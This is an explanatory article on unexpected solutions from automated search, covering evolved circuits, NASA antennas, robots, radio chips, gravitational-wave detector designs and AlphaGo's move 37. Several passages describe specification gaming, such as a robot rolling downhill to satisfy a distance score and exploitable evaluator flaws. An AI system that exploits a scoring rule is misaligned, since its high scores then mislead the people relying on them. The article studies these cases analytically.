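# Unexpected Solutions in AI Experiments on Successively Harder Tasks

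## What are these experiments, and when is a solution unexpected but effective?

In many artificial intelligence experiments, researchers set a task, write a scoring rule that gives each attempt a number, and run a program that uses these scores to improve its attempts. When the program has solved the task, the researchers set a harder one. Engineers have designed electronic circuits this way. Other researchers have trained programs to play games and, more recently, applied language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text or code) to open problems in mathematics. The program sometimes reaches a high score in a way the researchers did not foresee. Some of these solutions are real advances, while others satisfy the scoring rule without doing anything that anybody wanted.

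### The shared design

Researchers call the scoring rule a fitness function in evolutionary algorithms and a reward in reinforcement learning, and programmers may call it a test suite or an evaluator. It is always automatic, so a program can make thousands or millions of attempts with nobody watching. A person usually looks at an attempt only after it has scored well, so an odd solution can get that far unnoticed.

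*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes current search systems as a loop with three roles. A search algorithm selects some past candidates, a proposer writes a new candidate from them, and an evaluator scores the result, which then goes into an archive. This description fits much older experiments almost as well. The proposer has changed the most. It used to make random changes to a list of numbers, and now it is often a language model writing a program. In AgentDiscover, the model also decides which past attempts to look at, while the evaluator runs on a separate server that the model cannot tamper with. Each candidate *x* receives a score *E*(*x*), and the aim is to find a candidate with a high score within a fixed budget of evaluations. What the researchers want from *x* affects the search only through *E*.

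In a hypothetical experiment, a laboratory wants a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Each controller for the robot is a set of twelve numbers, three for each leg, which determine how far the leg swings, how fast it swings, and when in the cycle it starts. The score is the distance in metres between the robot's starting point and its position after 20 seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar rule to explain what a fitness function is. The first task is a flat floor ten metres long. Once most of the controllers reach the far wall, the score no longer distinguishes the good ones from the better ones, so the laboratory moves the robot to sloping ground and then to steps.

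### Two ways to search

An evolutionary algorithm would go about the first task like this:

1. Create 100 controllers, each with twelve random numbers. Most of the robots topple at once, and the best lurches forward 40 centimetres.
2. Run every controller in the simulator and record its distance.
3. Keep the 20 controllers with the longest distances and delete the rest.
4. Copy the survivors until there are 100 again, changing a number or two at random in each copy.
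5. Return to step 2.

Most of the random changes do harm. A few add some centimetres, and the copies that carry them survive the next round, so small gains accumulate over hundreds of rounds. When the laboratory switches to sloping ground, the same loop can start from the last population instead of from random numbers. The procedure contains no description of a step, a stride or balance, and its only information about the task is one number per robot.

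Some experiments with digital evolution have no explicit scoring rule. Lehman and colleagues explain that small self-copying programs can instead compete for processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves fastest spread. Biologists and computer scientists use such systems mainly to study evolution itself. Without a target, it is harder to say that an outcome is not what the researchers wanted.

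Reinforcement learning works on a finer scale. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview, sets out the vocabulary. An agent (here the robot's control program) has a policy, a rule that takes the current state and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward. For the robot, the state might be its joint angles and tilt, the action a push at each joint, and the reward the distance it gained in the last tenth of a second. The return from time *t* onward adds up the rewards that follow, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1:

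*G*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + γ*r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>t+2</sub> + …

The discount factor γ helps determine what kind of solution the agent learns. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the robot would learn whatever push moves it furthest in the next instant, even if that push makes it fall.

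One of the earliest training methods of this type is REINFORCE, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, traces to a paper of 1992. The program runs some episodes with its current policy, works out the return that followed each action, and then adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α · average over episodes of Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> *G*<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>)

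Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the policy picks action *a*<sub>t</sub> in state *s*<sub>t</sub>, the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> gives the direction to change θ to make that action more probable, and α scales the change. The return weights the update, so the more reward followed an action, the more the update raises that action's probability.

For example, suppose the robot is tilting forward and can take a long step or a short one. The policy picks the long step with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>), which is 50% at θ = 0. In one episode the robot takes the long step and then covers 4 metres; in another it takes the short step and covers 1 metre. The gradient term is 1 − *p* = 0.5 for the long step and −*p* = −0.5 for the short one, so the average weighted by distance is (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5)/2 = 0.75. With α = 0.4, θ rises to 0.3 and the probability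 of a long step rises to about 57%.

Two episodes are very little evidence, and the robot may have been lucky. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the estimate is correct on average but can vary a great deal, because sensor noise, contact with the ground or an exploratory action can give episodes with similar starts very different returns. Training therefore takes many episodes. The evolutionary algorithm scores a whole controller by its final distance, whereas REINFORCE gives credit to particular actions. Neither method is given the laboratory's reasons for wanting a robot that walks.

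### Surprise and creativity

The most widely used definitions come from Lehman and colleagues, whose collection appeared in revised form in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Surprise in this sense depends on the experimenter, so the same walking gait may surprise one researcher but not another who has seen it before.

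They adopt what they call the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative product is both original and effective. The definition requires no foresight or intention in whatever made the product, so they can apply it to biological evolution. Surprise and creativity can easily occur separately. A program that slowly fills up with useless code may surprise its author without being effective at anything, and a new bridge design can be original and effective while turning out exactly as its engineers planned.

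"Effective" can mean that an attempt raises the score or that it does the job the score was meant to measure. Lehman and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this distinction and compare a program that games its fitness function to a lawyer who finds a loophole, whom people often call creative. But anyone judging what a system has achieved needs to separate the two meanings.

### Why an algorithm can surprise its author

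Even a careful reading may not show an algorithm's author everything it could do, although the author wrote every line and the instructions are unambiguous. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

That is true, but the robot example requires only a much weaker claim. If each of the robot's twelve numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10<sup>12</sup> possible controllers, and a computer testing a thousand a second would need about 32 years to try them all. The author knows precisely how the search works and how it scores a controller, but does not know which of the trillion controllers score highest. The purpose of the experiment was to find that out.

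People also narrow down the possibilities before they start. When engineers think of walking, they picture an upright body and alternating legs, and overlook most of the trillion controllers without noticing. Random variation does not exclude controllers in this way. Lehman and colleagues add that fitness functions often leave out knowledge so familiar to experts that they don't think to write it down. The functions then allow solutions that an expert would have thought too absurd to forbid.

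An unexpected solution tends to look obvious once somebody has explained it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out give that outcome a higher probability than people who do not know (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*). In the classic experiment, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a historical or clinical event with four possible outcomes. Four of the groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of these groups the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

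The evidence for the effect is good, but less uniform than its fame suggests. FORRT's public record of replication attempts lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiment in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, with 890 participants, and two failures. A later study by Slovic and Fischhoff, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, is closer to the present subject because it concerned the results of scientific experiments. FORRT lists one replication of it, which succeeded with 608 participants and a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. So if a reader finds an evolved gait obvious, that is weak evidence that the researchers could have predicted it. A note of what they expected, written before the run, would be much better evidence, but few of these experiments come with one.

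### How far the collection can be trusted

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which covers the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who had run the experiments told the stories themselves and became co-authors. After reading through the anecdotes, the organisers sorted them into four groups:

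- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the scoring rule asked for something other than what the experimenter had in mind.
- **Unintended debugging:** the search found and used a fault in the software or hardware.
- **Exceeded experimenter expectations:** the search produced a legitimate solution better than, or different from, anything the experimenter thought it would.
- **Convergence with biology:** the result resembled something in nature, although nobody had built the resemblance in.

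First-hand accounts from many separate laboratories are good evidence that such events happen with different algorithms and kinds of task, but they give almost no evidence of how often. The organisers asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and nobody counted the runs that ended as expected. The sizes of the four groups don't show how common each kind of event is either, because entertaining stories were more likely to be submitted and chosen. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common rather than exceptional. They may well be right, but they base that conclusion more on their experience of the field than on the 32 stories, and they propose a survey of researchers to measure the frequency.

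Unexpected solutions can also be underreported. Scientific papers normally report the final, successful version of an experiment, so an exploit that took up a month of somebody's time may go unpublished. A researcher looking back twenty years could also remember being less surprised than they were. The true rate of unexpected solutions could be higher or lower than a reader of the collection would guess.

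*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a second well-known list with the same limits. It gathers around 60 cases in which a system met an objective as literally stated without achieving the intended outcome. Because the list contains only such failures, it cannot show how common they are relative to unexpected solutions that were sound.

### Three kinds of unexpected solution

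To judge what a system has achieved with a high-scoring attempt, we need to know whether the attempt does what the task setter wanted and whether it still works when conditions change. The walking robot illustrates each combination of these that needs a name.

| | Does what the task setter wanted? | Works under other conditions? | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid solution that holds widely** | Yes | Yes | A gait that also copes with carpet, gravel and a heavier body |
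| **Valid solution that works only under the test's conditions** | Yes | No | A gait whose timing depends on the exact springiness of the simulated floor |
| **Exploit** | No | Sometimes | On sloping ground, the robot folds its legs and rolls downhill |

The rolling robot shows why robustness should not be the only check. It would score well on any downhill slope, but it cannot walk. It appeared only when the laboratory made the task harder, because folding the legs gains nothing on a flat floor. A harder task can expose a gait that depended on one floor, but it can also let a robot exploit a scoring rule that had worked well until then.

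Lehman and colleagues have no separate group for valid solutions that work only under the test's conditions, but the idea is familiar in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a video game that generates a new level each time, so the agent has to cope with a range of related environments instead of fitting itself to one. The overview distinguishes this from coping with unfamiliar situations within a single environment. For example, a robot might recover from every stumble on one floor but fall over on a different floor.

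Their first two groups are mostly exploits. Under unintended debugging, however, they include a robot arm that reached its target by swinging its elbow while its main motor was disabled. This looks more like a valid solution to a task that had accidentally become harder.

The line between a valid solution and an exploit depends on what the task setter wanted, which is often vague. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. They add that the purpose of the experiment matters. A loophole is as good as skilful play if researchers use a video game only to find out whether a learning algorithm can raise a score, but it is useless if they want a robot to stack blocks. Lehman and colleagues count as legitimate the solution found by a six-legged robot that had to move without its feet touching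 the ground, which was to turn over and walk on its elbows. An engineer who needed the robot's back free for cargo would have rejected that solution.

Many cases are clearer. While testing AgentDiscover, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and corrected exploitable flaws in several evaluators from earlier work. No one would defend a program that scored well by exploiting such a flaw as a solution to the task, yet other researchers had already used those evaluators to score their own systems.

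## What has automated search found in circuits, antennas, robots and physics experiments?

One of the most closely studied unexpected solutions is a small circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. Early researchers in evolved electronics mostly scored candidate circuits in a simulator, but Thompson scored his on a real chip. His circuits could therefore benefit from any physical effect in the chip, including effects that no engineer would have thought to simulate.

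### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The chip in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 grid of logic cells. A string of 1,800 bits describes a complete circuit by specifying what each of these cells computes and where it sends its signals.

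The input was a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. With a clock this would be easy, because the circuit could count ticks during each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought 100 such cells could not distinguish the tones.

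He started with 50 random strings. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and derived the other 49 from parents picked by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To score a circuit, his equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The scoring rule was:

fitness = (1/10) · | *k*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>1 kHz bursts</sub> *i*<sub>t</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>10 kHz bursts</sub> *i*<sub>t</sub> |

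Here *i*<sub>t</sub> is the integrator's reading at the end of burst *t*, *k*<sub>1</sub> is 1/30,730.746 and *k*<sub>2</sub> is 1/30,527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output differs a lot between the two tones. Because the formula takes the absolute value, either tone may get the high voltage, and the best circuits switched from one arrangement to the other partway through the run.

The two constants differ by only 0.7%, but the experiment depended on that difference. With both set to 1, a useless circuit that merely connected its input to its output received a small score, because the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones. The search got stuck on such circuits, so Thompson measured the constants that would give them a score of zero. An earlier scoring rule had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates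 a logical 1 from a logical 0, so a slight shift in the right direction did not improve a circuit's score.

No circuit in the first population could do the task. The best one held its output at 5 volts whatever the input, and scored just above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The output looked clean by generation 3,500, the remaining spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. At five seconds each, the 250,000 tests would take about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

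Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, froze its output at a constant value, and left it frozen if the circuit performed as well as before. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, but the circuit still performed worse when he froze them. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet freezing it made the circuit perform much worse. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

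This was possible because a logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. It behaves like a gate only if designers follow rules that give it time to settle at 0 or 1. Thompson's search had no such rules and scored only the output.

*On Evolvable Hardware*, a review by Gordon and Bentley, reports that Adrian Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell spent months analysing the circuit but could not fully explain how it keeps time. All activity dies away within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this. The influence of the unconnected cells is better understood. They lie on or beside the paths of signals whose exact delay matters, and freezing them probably changes that delay.

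### How fragile the circuit was

Retellings tend to exaggerate the circuit's fragility. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. The chip's case was between about 26°C and 36°C during evolution, and Thompson found that the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Beyond it, performance declined gradually. At 43°C, the output for one of the tones dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit also worked at frequencies that weren't used during its evolution. It gave a steady 5 volts at every frequency he tried from 4.5 kHz up and a steady 0 volts from 1.6 kHz down.

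The circuit depended on its particular patch of silicon, though less than its reputation suggests. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population immediately came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. In the terms used earlier for the walking robot, the circuit is a valid solution partly tied to the conditions of the test.

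Thompson had already proposed in 1996 to remedy this by scoring each circuit on about ten chips held at different temperatures and supply voltages. According to Gordon and Bentley, he later continued the evolution on five chips kept at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, and some robustness evolved in four of five cases. In another experiment, Thompson and Layzell again scored circuits under varied conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that a circuit could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock and behaved the same in a digital simulator as on the chip, so the search could also find circuits that did not rely on unexplained physics. Because the experiment combined the clock with varied conditions, it does not show how much each contributed.

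### Antennas for three satellites

Thompson could test designs on real hardware because a computer can rewire an FPGA almost instantly. Building thousands of antennas to compare them is impractical, so antenna designers search in an electromagnetic simulator and build only the best designs. The simulator therefore has to be accurate.

NASA tested this approach in practice on its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which launched three satellites of about 25 kilograms each in March 2006 to study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. Its gain, which compares the signal in a given direction with that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions, had to be at least 0 decibels at angles between 40° and 80° from the vertical.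 Its standing wave ratio, which rises above 1 when the antenna reflects power back instead of radiating it, had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

In one of the team's two evolutionary algorithms, each candidate was a short set of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. The instructions described one arm, and the program made the full antenna from four copies of it. The simulator then gave it a score, with lower being better:

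*F* = reflection score × gain error × outlier score

The outlier score depended on the number of directions in which the gain fell below the minimum. The reflection score put strong pressure on candidates that missed the requirement, less on those that met it, and none once the ratio was below 1.1. The search therefore gained nothing by improving a feature that was already good enough.

The resulting antenna met the requirements and was going through flight tests when the mission changed to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40° of straight up. A symmetrical antenna with four arms has a blind spot directly above it, so the team switched to a single arm without branches. They also replaced the outlier score with one that rewarded even coverage all round, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. Within one month of the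 change, the team had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes of both, according to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*.

The engineers were responsible for much of the speed. They worked out that four arms could not meet the new requirement and rewrote the scoring rule. The algorithm then found a shape for the one remaining arm. Linden and colleagues say expert designers would be unlikely to produce that shape.

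A contractor had designed an antenna for the same mission by conventional methods, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On a mock-up of the satellite, which carries one antenna on top and one underneath, Linden and colleagues measured an efficiency of 38% with two of the contractor's antennas, 80% with one of each, and 93% with two evolved ones. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, and the contractor's about five. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) makes a more modest claim, that the best antennas from its two algorithms were "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Only three evolved antennas flew, and the three satellites had six antenna positions between them, so the 93% figure, which requires two evolved antennas per satellite, cannot apply to the whole mission. Because the comparison includes only one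 conventional design, it is also weak evidence of what another team of engineers might have achieved by hand. Still, an evolved design was good enough for NASA to fly, and it worked in orbit.

### Robots that moved in unplanned ways

Several robots in Lehman and colleagues' collection did what their scoring rule was meant to measure, unlike the simulated creatures that fell over when Karl Sims scored them for speed.

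The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows came from a project by Cully and colleagues, who wanted a robot with a broken leg or motor to find a new way of walking in under two minutes. To prepare for such damage, they built a large library of gaits in simulation. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate of every type instead of only the best overall. They classified each gait by the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground. The library included a slot for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team assumed would stay empty.

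The search filled that slot with the elbow walk because it looked for the fastest gait in every slot and the score did not require the robot to stay upright. An algorithm that kept only the fastest gaits overall would probably have discarded early, clumsy versions of the elbow walk. The measurement also left out the first few tenths of a second, so the feet could touch the floor while the robot turned over.

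In the second case, which also used MAP-Elites, Ecarlat and colleagues had a robot arm move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close, and expected the arm to be limited to pushing the box. Instead, the arm swept across the table and hit the box in a way that forced the fingers apart, so that they closed around it. This worked because an outside force could still move the fingers. The score counted the places the box reached, and a gripped box can reach many more than a pushed one. This was a valid way to move the box, but it defeated the purpose of a follow-up experiment about an arm that could not grip.

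Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici worked with physical robots that had two wheels and two light sensors. The textbook way to make such a robot drive towards a lamp is to connect each sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot keeps turning towards the brighter side. Watson and Ficici let an evolutionary algorithm set the connection strengths to see whether it would find this solution. Many of the robots instead spun their way to the lamp in loops, and some reversed into it.

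The researchers could explain this result. The textbook solution needs a delicate balance between the connections, so only a tiny share of the possible settings produces it, while a very large share produces spinning. A search that starts from random settings is far more likely to find a spinner, which it can then improve steadily through small changes that tighten or loosen the loops. Spinning also still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough. It was less sensitive to differences between individual robots, and spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners.

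Mitri and colleagues gave small two-wheeled robots a blue light and rewarded them for finding food, represented by a red lamp. The researchers expected competing robots to keep their blue lights off near the food. Some still lit up, but drove behind the food where their rivals could not see them, which protected it just as well as staying dark. Lehman and colleagues learned this detail through a personal communication, so it rests on less evidence than the published experiments.

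### Radio chips whose designers cannot explain them

More recent searches have produced chips for phones, car radar and other wireless devices. Engineers normally assemble the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals in these chips from familiar parts such as spiral inductors. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a different method that Vinay Chenna developed with Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. Their program divides up to seven stacked layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It then adds or removes metal at random, simulates the whole circuit after each change, and undoes the change if performance has not improved.

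The finished layouts look like QR codes. The program considers only layouts that existing factories can produce, and Tower Semiconductor, a chip manufacturer, has made the chips with its standard processes. One result is a power amplifier smaller than a grain of rice that is over 30% efficient at the frequencies car radar uses. Gruet reports that design time fell from 6–12 months to two weeks or less. Her article comes from the university's own engineering school and has no table comparing the chips with rivals, so its only support for the claim that these designs beat conventional ones is the designers' own statements. Gruet also writes that the program runs until it reaches the best possible design, but a few thousand trials cannot show that a design is the best when a single component has some 10<sup>324</sup> possible layouts.

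Neither Chenna nor Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, can explain why the layouts work so well. Thompson's circuit was mysterious for a different reason, because it used an effect that the simulator did not reproduce. The radio chips were designed using a simulator and worked when Tower made them, so the simulator must model the relevant physics fairly well. Engineers still lack a shorter explanation, in terms of parts with separate functions, that they could use to design the next chip by hand.

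A group under Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton, with partners in India, had already used a related method. Its neural network takes an image of a metal structure and predicts the structure's behaviour across a range of frequencies, which replaces the slow simulation. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that this cuts weeks of skilled work to hours. The group also had its designs manufactured, and All About Circuits reports that the finished circuits, including a broadband amplifier, performed strongly. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

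A neural network can evaluate a layout almost instantly, but only after training on many simulated examples. Chenna estimates that generating enough examples for his layered designs would take several decades. His program needs no examples, but it has to simulate every change in full. Gruet adds that the earlier Princeton work was limited to a single layer of metal.

### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

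Gravitational-wave detectors are the most expensive instruments in this line of work, and their new designs are the furthest from being built. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and recombines it. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, which alters the recombined light. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beamsplitters (partly transparent mirrors that divide a beam). The journal *Physical Review X* published the work in April 2025.

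Searching for designs is difficult because ten mirrors and beamsplitters allow more than 100 million layouts, not counting choices of distance and laser power. Krenn and colleagues simulated a grid of identical cells instead of searching the layouts one by one. Each cell has a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all light through is effectively absent, so the program can change the layout by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. With the right settings, the grid reproduces the design of Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors.

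Their search program, Urania, worked roughly as follows:

1. Fill a pool with thousands of random settings of the grid, sometimes adding good designs from earlier searches.
2. Pick designs from the pool, favouring the better ones, and add a little noise to each.
3. Improve about 1,000 of them in parallel by following the slope of the score.
4. Put each improved design back in place of the old one.
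5. Meanwhile, remove parts that have no effect on sensitivity and add the simpler designs to the pool.

The score measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies and included penalties for laser power that would distort the optics or overload the light detector. With fewer frequencies, Urania returned designs whose very narrow resonances made them extremely sensitive at exactly the tested frequencies but of little use in between. Progress came in jumps separated by long plateaus. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor core.

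To make the comparison fair, Krenn and colleagues first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's planned settings for each frequency range. A design therefore needed a better layout, not just better-tuned parts, to beat this baseline. They report 50 such designs, although their breakdown by target adds up to 59. The largest gain in sensitivity over the optimised Voyager was 4.2-fold for a general-purpose detector and 5.3-fold for one aimed at the aftermath of neutron star collisions.

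The neutron-star design had an average sensitivity gain of 4.1, so it could see 4.1 times as far and observe 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space. This is the basis for the paper's figure of a possible 68.7-fold increase in the number of events. That figure applies to the original, complicated design. The version that the researchers simplified enough to understand is half as sensitive, so it can observe only an eighth of that volume.

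These comparisons also leave out thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for their simplified designs, those with very short cavities between light mirrors had far too much. They reran the optimisation with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres, which reduced the noise. The general-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Krenn and colleagues also say that control of the instrument and its tolerance to lost light need detailed study.

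The researchers could explain several of the designs, unlike the makers of the radio chips. Most of the designs they examined send laser light into the arms from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager uses one 152-watt laser, and it has one fewer thing to keep aligned. But its two lasers must stay precisely synchronized, which may be difficult with current technology. The design for detecting supernovae bounces light off 10-gram mirrors that move under the light's pressure. In the simulation, this amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

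Nobody has built any of these detectors. A few could become upgrades to existing observatories, but only after successful testing, according to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a report on the journal article. Later work has mainly made the search faster or changed its method. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a 2026 talk, Klimesch and Krenn present a simulator built for rapid optimisation and argue that researchers will need new tools to understand the unconventional designs. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to simulated detectors, and *ADAPT for Science* (2026) gives the design task to a team of AI agents. ADAPT also scores candidate designs in a simulator, at 100 frequencies between 20 and 5,000 Hz.

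## What has reinforcement learning found in games?

Games are easy to score because their rules determine who has won. Researchers can test a strange move by seeing whether it wins games, whereas they would have to build the gravitational-wave detectors to find out whether those work. The best-known examples come from three programs that DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, published between 2015 and 2018. One played Atari video games, AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaZero played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. These programs are no longer current research, and researchers increasingly use games to test general-purpose language models instead.

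### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions that learn from examples.

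The policy network gives each legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions on an internet Go server to predict a human expert's next move, with 57% accuracy on positions outside its training data. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind used the copy's self-play games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

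The weaker, human-trained policy network guided the search better than its stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the copy concentrated on a single best move.

For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search stores the policy network's probability *P*, the number of visits *N* so far, and the average evaluation *Q* of the positions that followed. It then repeats these steps many times:

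1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest *Q* + *u* at each turn until the search reaches a position it has not explored.
2. Evaluate that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude game played to the end.
3. Update *Q* and *N* for every move along the way.

The term *u* is a bonus that encourages the search to try moves it has rarely visited:

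*u*(*s*, *a*) ∝ *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

An example with two moves shows how the search can choose an unlikely one. Suppose the familiar move has a probability of 0.95 and leads to positions worth 0.10, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The unlikely move has a probability of 0.05 and leads to positions worth 0.30. The bonus is 5*P*/(1 + *N*), and an untried move starts with *Q* = 0.

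| Visits to familiar move | Visits to odd move | *Q* + *u*, familiar | *Q* + *u*, odd | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.750 | 0.250 | Familiar |
| 30 | 0 | 0.253 | 0.250 | Familiar |
| 31 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.250 | Odd |
| 31 | 1 | 0.248 | 0.425 | Odd |
| 31 | 69 | 0.248 | 0.304 | (search ends) |

The search visits the familiar move 31 times first. By then its bonus has shrunk so much that the search tries the odd move, and it makes all the remaining visits there because that move has a better evaluation. AlphaGo would play the odd move because it has 69 visits and the familiar move has 31.

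If the odd move had a probability of 1 in 10,000, its bonus in this example would be 0.0005, and the search would never try it. AlphaGo's full formula avoids this by also multiplying the bonus by the square root of the position's total visits, so an untried move's bonus keeps growing. With the other numbers unchanged, the search would first try such a move after nearly 60,000 visits.

### Move 37

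In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in a match in Seoul. Several of AlphaGo's moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), posted during the match. The most famous was move 37. AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Professional commentators first took it for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*.

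Go players call this kind of move a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gains territory there while the attacker gains influence over the centre. Players usually make it on the fourth line, where the opponent gets only a narrow strip. They were traditionally taught that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away too much territory.

The move worked because central influence was worth more in this position than the traditional rule implied. Black's stone limited how far White could expand inwards from the right, and it supported Black's other stones. AlphaGo's networks estimated the chance of winning rather than the amount of territory, so AlphaGo could give up some points at the edge to make a win more likely. AlphaGo won the game, but a single game cannot show how much one move contributed.

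AlphaGo itself calculated the 1 in 10,000 chance of a player selecting the move, according to a Google Arts & Culture caption by Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015. The figure, presumably the policy network's output, is a model's estimate of human behaviour rather than a count of human games. Probabilities this small are hard to check, so only its rough size matters. The blogger katbailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high action value (the *Q* in the formula) to overcome such a low probability.

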